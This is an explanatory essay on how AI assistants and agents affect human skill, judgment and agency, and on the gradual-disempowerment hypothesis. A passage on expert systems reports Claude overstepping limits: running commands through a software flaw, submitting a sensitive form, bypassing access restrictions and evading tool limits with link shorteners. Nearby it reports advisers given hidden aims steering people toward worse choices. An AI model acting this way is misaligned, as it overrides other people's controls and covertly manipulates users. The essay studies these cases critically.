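People have always dropped some skills and gained others. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which let accountants spend less time on sums and more on tax strategy. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* that handing over mental work can free people for more demanding thinking but can also wear away their abilities.

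Losing a skill can even be a good bargain for the people who depend on it. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of every 100 patients on her own and in 33 with AI. After a year of relying on the AI, she finds them in only 22 when it is off. If it is on for 80 percent of her patients, her overall rate is:

0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 22 = 30.8

Her patients are better off than before, even though she has become worse at her job. If the AI is on for only half of them, the rate is 27.5 and they are slightly worse off. They do as well as before if the AI is on for about 55 percent of them.

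The doctor's figures are invented, but a large American study suggests that the benefit of AI can outweigh any loss of skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for military veterans. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received AI devices and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. If doctors at the hospitals with AI lost any skill, the loss was too small to cancel the benefit. On the Polish figures, by contrast, the benefit would never outweigh the loss, because doctors found fewer adenomas even with the AI on than they had before it was introduced.

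A reliable machine can still break down, so it also matters whether the work can wait. A hospital can postpone most colonoscopies until somebody repairs the system, but an aircraft in flight can't wait. Bainbridge thought people who might have to take over within minutes needed frequent practice.

The reply about old skills and new ones fails when people need the lost skill to judge the machine. The doctor's bargain depends on the figure of 33. If a software update lowered it to 25, the AI would stop marking some adenomas, and nothing on the screen would show that it had missed them. The hospital could discover this only by having someone who can find adenomas without AI examine the same patients, or by waiting for some of them to develop cancer.

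People can often judge a machine's work without being able to do it themselves, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with the calculus program MACSYMA. A bank can see how many of its approved borrowers repay, even if none of its staff can still assess a loan application. But it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out whether its refusals are right, the bank needs either to have a loan officer who can still judge such cases or to lend to some of the people its program rejects.

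Programmers who supervise AI agents are in a similar position. They can test the code an agent writes, but somebody has to know what to test for and recognise mistakes that the tests miss. Shen and Tamkin measured these abilities in their quiz and left out code writing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills it requires. The programming trial doesn't show this, but it suggests that people who let an AI do unfamiliar work may be unable to check it afterwards.

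People can keep a skill and still be misled by a machine's mistakes. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and another in which doctors with training in AI still followed its mistakes. A doctor who knows what a tumour looks like can still overlook one because the machine didn't mark it.

Not everyone needs to keep every skill. A hospital might need only a few doctors who regularly work without AI, as long as they examine enough patients to notice when the machine gets worse. It would have to choose them deliberately, because ordinary records may not show who still has the skill. In the puzzle experiment, people later did worse alone than their performance with help had suggested. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale in current data on AI use, which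 capture people's use of existing skills much more readily than their learning of new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

The problem is most serious for trainees. Calafiore quotes an editorial warning that AI could become a crutch for them and hide their weaknesses until somebody takes it away. The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about this, because all the doctors in them had a chance to learn what an adenoma looks like before a machine began pointing it out. Even the less experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began, and the Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000.

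## Who makes the decisions when people work with AI agents?

Someone can keep every skill a job requires and still leave its decisions to a machine. People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumed division of labor, in which the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret unclear evidence. In October 2026, three researchers published a trial that tested this assumption on people who do such work for a living.

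### Five decisions and a coin

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave a realistic job to 50 specialists in causal inference, the practice of estimating what effect something had, often from ordinary records. The specialists worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on request. Anthropic, the company behind the trial, also makes Claude Code.

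The client was a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which subsidised an advisory service that farms could join if they wished. Its board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted a rise in productivity of about 3 to 4 percent. Each analyst had to make four decisions about method and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes the two options for each:

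| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| How to average the results | Weight farms by production | Count every farm equally |
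| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

An analyst could defend either method in each row, but the choice could reverse the advice. Suppose there are only two farms. The large one grows 900 tonnes and gains 1 percent from the service, while the small one grows 100 tonnes and gains 10 percent. Counting the farms equally gives the average farm's gain, (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 percent, which is above what the board wanted. Weighting them by production gives the gain in the cooperative's total harvest, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percent, which is below it. Choosing a method therefore also means deciding whether small farms matter as much as large ones. MYCIN's rule for burned patients similarly contained a judgment about which mistakes to fear most.

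For each analyst and each of the five decisions, the researchers flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour, and put that choice in the agent's hidden instructions. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent was also told to stay honest, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

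### Influence where neither answer is wrong

Most research on automated advice counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice. That method works only when the right answer is known, and it can't easily distinguish influence from agreement. When a doctor and a program both diagnose appendicitis, the program's output may have influenced the doctor, or both diagnoses may be based on the same abdominal tenderness.

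The cooperative's data allowed two reasonable answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would support. Any tendency for analysts to agree with their agents would therefore reflect the agents' influence rather than the merits of the options. Because both answers were reasonable, an analyst who followed the agent hadn't made an error.

On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86 minus 14). If nobody chose an option merely to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72 percent of these decisions, and in the other 28 percent the analyst would have made the same choice whichever way it fell. In about half of the decisions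 the coin determined, it would have landed on the option the analyst would have chosen alone, so the agent probably changed the analyst's choice in about 36 percent of all cases.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, a gap that would arise by chance about 7 times in 100 if the agent's preference made no difference. But the agent had already influenced the four decisions on which the recommendation depended. Using only the agent's assigned preferences, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 86 percent, but the example of the two farms shows how an analyst could judge the final estimate independently after the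 agent has largely determined it.

Analysts often changed their minds even after forming an opinion. Those who had already taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the analyst did in 77 percent of decisions, and in 39 percent the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

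### Whose recommendation was it?

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that anyone had set the agent's preferences in advance.

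The 15 percent is less worrying than it sounds, because someone explaining why a method is suitable normally gives the reasons for it and needn't mention who thought of them. The analysts who felt the recommendation was their own may also have been partly right, since the agent had less direct influence on it than on the earlier decisions. But their accounts would mislead a manager who wanted to know how much of the analysis came from the agent.

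One could argue that these analysts lost no agency, because they heard an argument, could assess it, and accepted it. If a colleague had convinced them, nobody would say that the colleague had taken over their work. Raz might add that people who don't mind which of two defensible methods they use lose little by letting someone else choose.

The coin weakens this defence. Most of the analysts would apparently have found the opposite argument just as good if the coin had fallen the other way. They had reasons for their choice, but hadn't compared them with the reasons for the alternative. The choice of method also matters to the farmers and the board, who weren't involved in it. They might care a great deal whether small farms count equally, and they would assume that a specialist had considered it.

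People influence one another in similar ways, and the trial didn't compare the agent with a human adviser. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it. So AI didn't create the problem, but an AI agent that talks to an analyst throughout a job has more chances to cause it than a listed price does.

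### How far the trial reaches

The trial's most important limit is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. The trial therefore shows how far an agent can lead experts, which may be farther than agents usually do. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. This suggests that the agent has strong tendencies of its own, but it doesn't show how hard the agent would argue for those options.

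The analysts also worked on a single task with artificial data. They knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had advised the cooperative for ten years might well have insisted on a particular measure. More experienced and better-educated participants were not reliably harder to influence, but a trial of only 50 people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

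The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan beforehand stops researchers from looking at the results and then choosing the analysis that makes them look most impressive. A 72-point effect is too large for such a choice to explain, but the late registration is another reason not to read much into the weaker result for the recommendation.

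Eleven people in the study did the analysis without AI. 凤凰网 reports that 55 percent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Even with only 11 people in one group, such a wide gap in errors is unlikely to be luck. But the coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who used it, so part of the gap may reflect differences in ability or motivation between the groups.

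Even so, the board of a real cooperative would have good reason to prefer the analysts who used the agent, because their calculations were much more likely to be sound, although their decisions were less their own.

That benefit may depend on how people use an agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent to take a major American company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. People with more expertise often accepted finishing less so they could break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. They resemble the active technicians Roth and colleagues watched four decades earlier. The same doubt applies here, because the participants chose how much to delegate.

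### Approving and interrupting

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it carry on without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in everyday use, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By their 750th session, people did so in more than 40 percent.

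Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this difference to people switching from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. That would be a reasonable change, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless actions may no longer read them. Kuflik recommended much the same for anyone who delegates a task.

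The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions probably like the product more than those who gave up after ten, and they may be better programmers. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention, but nobody knows how many of the other 91 percent of turns also needed one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases), so at least some were following the work closely.

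The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, and on difficult tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35 percent of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This keeps the user involved, but in terms of the loan officer's four stages, the agent produces the options and the user only picks one, and may never learn about an approach the agent left out.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex. If the aim is to use human judgment where it matters most, people should be more involved in complex tasks, but the lower figure is expected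 because those tasks have more steps to approve. Claude classified the actions, which came from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were in software engineering.

Anthropic's economic researchers summarise the division of labour in coding as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. This is sensible for much software, and many users would be glad to leave choices such as variable names to the agent. But the cooperative's analysts also decided what to do, and their agent's influence on how to do it largely determined the answer.

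### Asking Claude what to do

People also bring decisions to AI assistants when no employer has asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. An AI system classified the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read them.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This overlaps with losing agency but isn't the same. A person may act very effectively on a false belief, and may lose a skill without being disempowered in this sense. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment in a conversation.

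Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Out of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions were less common, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

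With moderate cases included, the rate varied widely by subject. It was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent in those about health, and below 1 percent in those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Some people asked Claude for every message to a romantic interest, and it gave them exact wording, emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending. Others asked whether to shower or eat first.

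The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.018 percent of conversations, a user appeared to have acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and that they later regretted. One typical reaction was "It wasn't me." In 0.048 percent, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and often appeared to have acted on it. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

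Unlike the technicians who worked for a troubleshooting program, these users mostly asked for instructions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of positive ratings than average, but ratings were well below average where a user had later regretted an action. A company that trained its assistant only to earn immediate approval could therefore encourage behaviour that some users later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such responses much. The test used 360 artificial prompts, so it gives only a rough indication of what happens in training.

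In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. However, people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and the kind of people who leave them may have changed over the year. For example, as assistants improve, fewer people may complain about broken code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

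This evidence comes from one assistant, and the classifications were imperfect. Asking for advice is also not always a loss of agency. For example, someone who copies a polite message to her landlord because she hates writing such letters has got what she wanted.

### What has changed since expert systems

People worried about losing agency to machines that make decisions before AI agents existed, but six differences between agents and expert systems affect how serious that worry is. The comparison below describes typical cases. Some systems were exceptions, such as the Dutch programs that sent out decisions nobody had read.

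| | Typical expert system | Typical AI agent | Effect on the old worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One narrow subject | Almost any subject | Stronger |
| Output | Advice | Advice and actions | Stronger |
| Basis | Rules a person can read | Learned weights | Stronger where the work is hard to check |
| Interaction | Fixed questions | Open conversation that can persuade | Stronger |
| Accuracy | Often no better than its users | Often better than its users | Weaker about errors, stronger about dependence |
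| Speed | Waits for its user | Can work faster than people can follow | Stronger, unless people use the saved time to check |

Physicians could consult MYCIN only about infections, so it could influence only those decisions. The people in Sharma and colleagues' study asked the same assistant about their work and their marriages. This wider scope includes the decisions that people have most reason to make themselves, like the school leaver's choice of a career. It also has an advantage, because an agent can take account of the baker's stay in hospital if somebody mentions it, whereas the loan officer's screen had no field for it.

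People have less chance to prevent a mistake when software acts than when it only gives advice. MYCIN might name the wrong drug, but a doctor still had to prescribe it. When an agent acts without approval, the harm may be done before anyone can review the action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude went beyond what people had delegated to it, both in tests and in the company's own work. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

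Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and said that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic selected and assessed these examples itself, and they don't show how often such cases occur.

These cases do show a problem that hardly arose with programs that only printed text. Someone who delegates a goal usually delegates the choice of means too, but only among means they are entitled to use themselves. An assistant sent to find some figures for a manager may choose which archive to visit, but may not break into it. In these cases Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task, when it was somebody else's decision. The people who ran the websites had never used Claude or delegated anything to it,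 yet they lost some control over their own systems. This is therefore the clearest case in which the worry about losing human agency has grown.

It is less certain whether learned weights matter as much. Doctors could trace MYCIN's answers rule by rule, which users can't do with a language model. But a current model can give the medical reason behind a rule, which MYCIN couldn't. That reason is useful if the user can check it in a textbook, even though it may not describe how the model reached its answer. People can also test much of what agents produce, such as code. The loss of readable rules is most serious when people can't test the output, such as a judgment about how much a small farm should count.

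Open conversation may be the most important difference between AI agents and expert systems. In Woods's double bind, users couldn't in practice overrule the machine. Many of the analysts in the trial could have done so by typing one sentence, but they didn't want to. Keeping formal authority did little to preserve their influence.

The agent in that trial was honest. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that included dishonest ones. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option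 by about five to eight, and at least three quarters of people still called these advisers helpful.

Here, unlike in the trial with the cooperative, people who followed the advice were making a mistake. The two experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing an AI adviser's influence, whether or not it leads them to a worse choice. MYCIN's users at least knew when they disagreed with it, because the program printed its conclusion without trying to persuade them. Conversation can also help people resist, since a user can ask an agent for the best case against its own proposal, an option that many of the analysts never used.

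Early critics could point to programs that did worse than the people they advised, as Sutton did with the diagnosis of abdominal pain. Greater accuracy weakens that objection but strengthens the worry that people will lose control over decisions. If the trial's figures are roughly right, refusing an agent's help can now mean accepting many more serious errors. Those errors harm everyone who depends on the result, and a user's wish to stay in charge may not justify them.

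But as a machine improves, its users have less reason to look for its mistakes. At the trial's rates, someone reviewing analyses done without AI would find a serious flaw in about half of them. Someone reviewing analyses done with the agent would find one in about every 17 and might soon stop looking. A machine that helps most people can also lead the most skilled to make more mistakes. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer aid, in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion. And when two answers are equally defensible, people can't use the machine's accuracy to decide whether to defer to it.

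Wiener feared machines that finish before anyone understands what they are doing. That fear hardly applied to MYCIN, but it can apply to agents. In early 2026, a typical Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to follow. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and a user who comes back after 45 minutes may find far more work than she can review.

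The same speed could give people more control if they used it to compare alternatives. An analyst working by hand may have time to average the farms in only one way. An agent could do it both ways in minutes, and the analyst could then show the board that the advice depends on whether small farms count as much as large ones. The analysts in the trial who used AI finished 25 minutes sooner than those without it, which was probably enough time to make this comparison.

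## Could a whole society lose control of its decisions?

The agent that advised the farming cooperative's analysts nearly always chose the same options when left to itself. One board following such advice affects only its own cooperative. But if thousands of boards use the same agent, most of them will decide in the same way whether small farms count as much as large ones, without anyone in the country having debated the question.

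Each of those boards would have good reason to delegate, because it would get better calculations faster. An inspector who checked the boards one at a time might find nothing wrong. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose influence over its institutions in this way, as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden takeover.

### Drift that nobody chose

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the old idea that technology has escaped human control. He described how this could happen without machines having a will of their own. People build large technical systems for limited purposes, then rearrange their work, laws and habits to keep the systems running, with results nobody intended. Winner called one part of this process reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. Digital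 did something similar on a small scale when it adjusted its factory to suit XCON.

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes how machine learning could cause such a drift. Engineers can train a machine to improve almost anything they can measure, so it is easier to build a program that lowers the number of reported crimes than one that makes people safer. For a while, officials can spot the difference and correct the measure. Christiano feared that as such programs took over more of business and government, the measured results would keep looking good while people slowly lost the ability to change course.

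Better engineering might solve Christiano's problem, if it let people build their real goals into machines. But a society might lose control even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company they dislike, and these institutions need people in order to work at all. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

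A customer can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money from her own work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they are paid to. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of American output and labour's long-run share of output at about 60 percent. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money that went to wages goes to whoever owns the AI, and the customer has less to spend. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, so workers could move to others. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, which would leave them far fewer jobs to move to.

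States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments therefore had a reason to build schools and extend the vote, since they wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army. A state that got most of its money by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to include beliefs, values, art and media. A destructive ideology used to be limited because it needed living followers, and communities it ruined stopped spreading it. AI systems could write and spread ideas without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting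 could then produce similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because models reproduced it so easily.

The changes could also reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI makes more money and can spend some of it on lobbying for looser rules, which let it replace more staff. Its former employees can no longer strike and have less money to support a party that would tighten the rules.

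Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but have little influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mainly traces a path to the second, in which widespread AI use leads to job losses and people can't meet their basic needs. It suggests that society make sure those needs are met. That would prevent the worst poverty, but even a generous payment wouldn't give recipients influence over the people who decide whether to continue it.

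The most doubtful step is the claim that a state that doesn't need its citizens will neglect them. Governments already look after many people who will never work again. Norway gets a large part of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy that treats its citizens well. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs most of its citizens to work. Its example shows that a government can keep serving people when it depends on them less, but not what a government would do if it hardly depended on them at all.

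### Two haulage firms

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't.

Suppose two haulage firms compete for 1,000 delivery jobs a month, and both use an AI agent to prepare their quotes. A job earns a firm 100 before mistakes. The agent badly misprices 2 percent of jobs, and each of these mistakes costs the firm 1,000. A manager who approves every quote catches three quarters of the mistakes and adds 5 to the cost of each job. The average profit per job is then:

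With approval: 100 − 5 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 90

Without approval: 100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

The manager is worth her cost. If customers took their time comparing the quotes and the firms split the jobs equally, the firm with approval would earn 45,000 a month and the firm without it 40,000.

But suppose 80 percent of customers accept the first quote they receive. A firm that waits for its manager while its rival doesn't will get none of those customers and half of the rest, or 100 jobs. Its monthly profit depends on what both firms do:

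| | Rival waits for approval | Rival doesn't wait |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Firm doesn't wait | 72,000 | 40,000 |

Each firm earns more by not waiting, whatever the other does, so both stop waiting. Each then earns 40,000 instead of 45,000, and the number of badly mispriced jobs rises from 5 a month to 20. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

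This can happen even when speed doesn't matter very much. With these figures, dropping approval pays if more than one customer in eight takes the first quote.

The cost of mistakes matters more. If a mispriced job cost the firm 5,000 instead of 1,000, a firm without approval would win nearly every contract because it is faster, but it would average no profit, while a firm with approval would earn 70 a job. Competition therefore removes human approval most easily where mistakes cost the firm little, or where somebody else bears the loss, as happens with many decisions that affect the public.

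The futurist Jamais Cascio, writing in Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, expected AI to increasingly take charge, with declining human guidance, in situations where moving first brings an overwhelming advantage.

A firm might also find it hard to change its mind later. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon take over. If few people train as haulage managers, a firm that wants to bring back human approval may not find anyone who can tell a bad quote from a good one.

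Customers may use agents too. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address. For example, a manager could approve each of her firm's quotes without seeing that all the agents in the market were reacting to one another's prices and pushing them up.

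For a country to lose control of its future, the pressure that leads people to leave haulage quotes unchecked would also have to apply to hiring, investment, journalism and government. Everyone with the power to change the rules would also have to leave them unchanged.

### Wouldn't people notice?

In the example, both firms would be better off if a law required approval, so they might ask for such a law. More generally, people who saw their influence disappearing would presumably try to stop it.

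Kulveit and colleagues answer that the warning signs may be weak. People could get richer in a fast-growing economy while losing influence. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do everything. Companies that profit from automation would also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, and AI could give governments new ways to shape what people believe.

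That explains how a society might fail to act, but not how likely it is to fail. Companies don't all want the same thing, and those that sell to ordinary households have a strong interest in their customers having money. Societies have also restrained competition before, for instance by banning child labour and limiting working hours. But the workers who demanded shorter hours could strike, and strikes only work while employers need workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where people's influence comes from, rules will be easier to make early than late.

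*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair objection to the most extreme outcome, which requires machines that can replace people almost everywhere. If progress stopped while hospitals still needed nurses and armies still needed soldiers, those people would keep some bargaining power. But people could still lose some of their influence if AI replaced only part of their work.

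### When organisations change slowly

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that society will change at the same speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations can adapt than on how fast AI improves. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

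Narayanan and Kapoor had made a stronger version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They held that in many fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. MYCIN, which physicians never took up, fits that pattern. AI agents fit it less well, since Reid and colleagues report that organisations are deploying them rapidly, both internally and to serve customers. Both could be true, because a company can let an agent answer its emails much sooner than a regulator will let one run a nuclear plant.

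If organisations change slowly, people will have more time to notice a loss of influence and respond. But the hypothesis is already about gradual change, so a slower pace would do more to delay the loss than to prevent it.

The reasons organisations are slow strengthen this reply. A clinical trial takes years partly because it needs patients who agree to take part and officials who agree that the drug is safe, and any of them can refuse. Needing their consent slows the drug company down, but Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of dependence also keeps institutions serving people's interests. People keep some control as long as organisations still need their consent.

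Kapoor and colleagues don't want to keep every bottleneck, however. They ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps through more computer simulation. They also criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake, such as those who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Patients would benefit from faster trials, so it would be wrong to keep trials slow just to preserve somebody's veto. But a reformer who removes a delay should check whether it also gave somebody the power to say no, and whether they still need that power.

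### Which people are in control?

Some critics object to the idea that "humanity" could lose control, because most people never had it. A bank's customers didn't write its lending rules, and the driver with the missing traffic sign had no say in how the government designed its fines. Cascio noted that one could describe corporate rules and countless minor choices as an autonomous system that already makes decisions for people but doesn't have "a digital face" yet.

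The technology researcher danah boyd argued in her essay for Pew Research Center that it is more useful to ask who gains power. J. Nathan Matias, who leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, predicted that in 2035 people would be asking "which humans are in control", whether those humans understood their systems, and whether anyone would hold them accountable. The history of Dutch student grants supports this view, since the officials' discretion went to the people who designed the software.

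An episode from 2026 also supports it. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. The article presents this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it. The episode also shows that a government could still get a company to switch off powerful systems almost at once, although the customers who relied on those systems had no part in the decision.

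Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people, but they argue that societies must also consider an outcome in which much power passes to the AI systems themselves and even the people at the top lose it. AI systems may do so much work, so quickly, that nobody can oversee it closely. The managers of the two haulage firms illustrate this on a small scale. Each could switch off the agent, but neither could afford to, so it would be misleading to say that they had gained control from their customers.

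The two outcomes may look much the same to an ordinary citizen, but they need different responses. If a few companies have the power, a parliament can break them up or regulate them. If competition is forcing every company to give up decisions it would rather keep, breaking companies up could make the problem worse by adding competitors.

A small ruling group would also be more dangerous with AI. Rulers have always needed people to collect their taxes and fight their wars, and those people could refuse. The argument about dependence therefore matters even to someone who thinks humans will always be in charge.

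### What experts expect

Saeri and colleagues included the loss of human agency among the 24 AI risks that their panel assessed in late 2025. Their definition covers people handing key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce people's control. The possible results it lists are feeling disempowered, being less able to shape one's own life, and mental decline. Of the panel's 272 experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk.

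Loss of agency ranked outside the top five risks for severity. False information, which ranked fifth, scored 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the top risk scored 3.49, so loss of agency could have missed the top five by very little. It was also outside the top five when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Even assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts' average estimate was at least 5 percent for every risk and above 10 percent for five of them. Loss of agency was not among those five, so its average estimate was between about 5 and 10 percent.

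The panel placed two risks that are part of the argument for gradual disempowerment among the five most severe, above loss of agency: competition between AI developers or states, and the concentration of power. Experts may therefore be more worried about the causes of disempowerment than the ranking of loss of agency suggests. Dependence on AI also had its own category, "overreliance and unsafe use", which came eighth among the experts' greatest concerns but only twentieth for severity.

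The most important limit is the five-year horizon. An expert convinced that people would lose control by 2060 could still give loss of agency a low score for 2030. One expert named it as a top concern because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, which might offer the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts may find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from an attack than from gradual social change. The experts were AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who study a danger may overrate it.

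Technology experts were more pessimistic in an older survey, which asked a different question. In the summer of 2022, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked them whether AI systems would, by 2035, let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) reports that 56 percent of the 540 respondents said no and 44 percent said yes.

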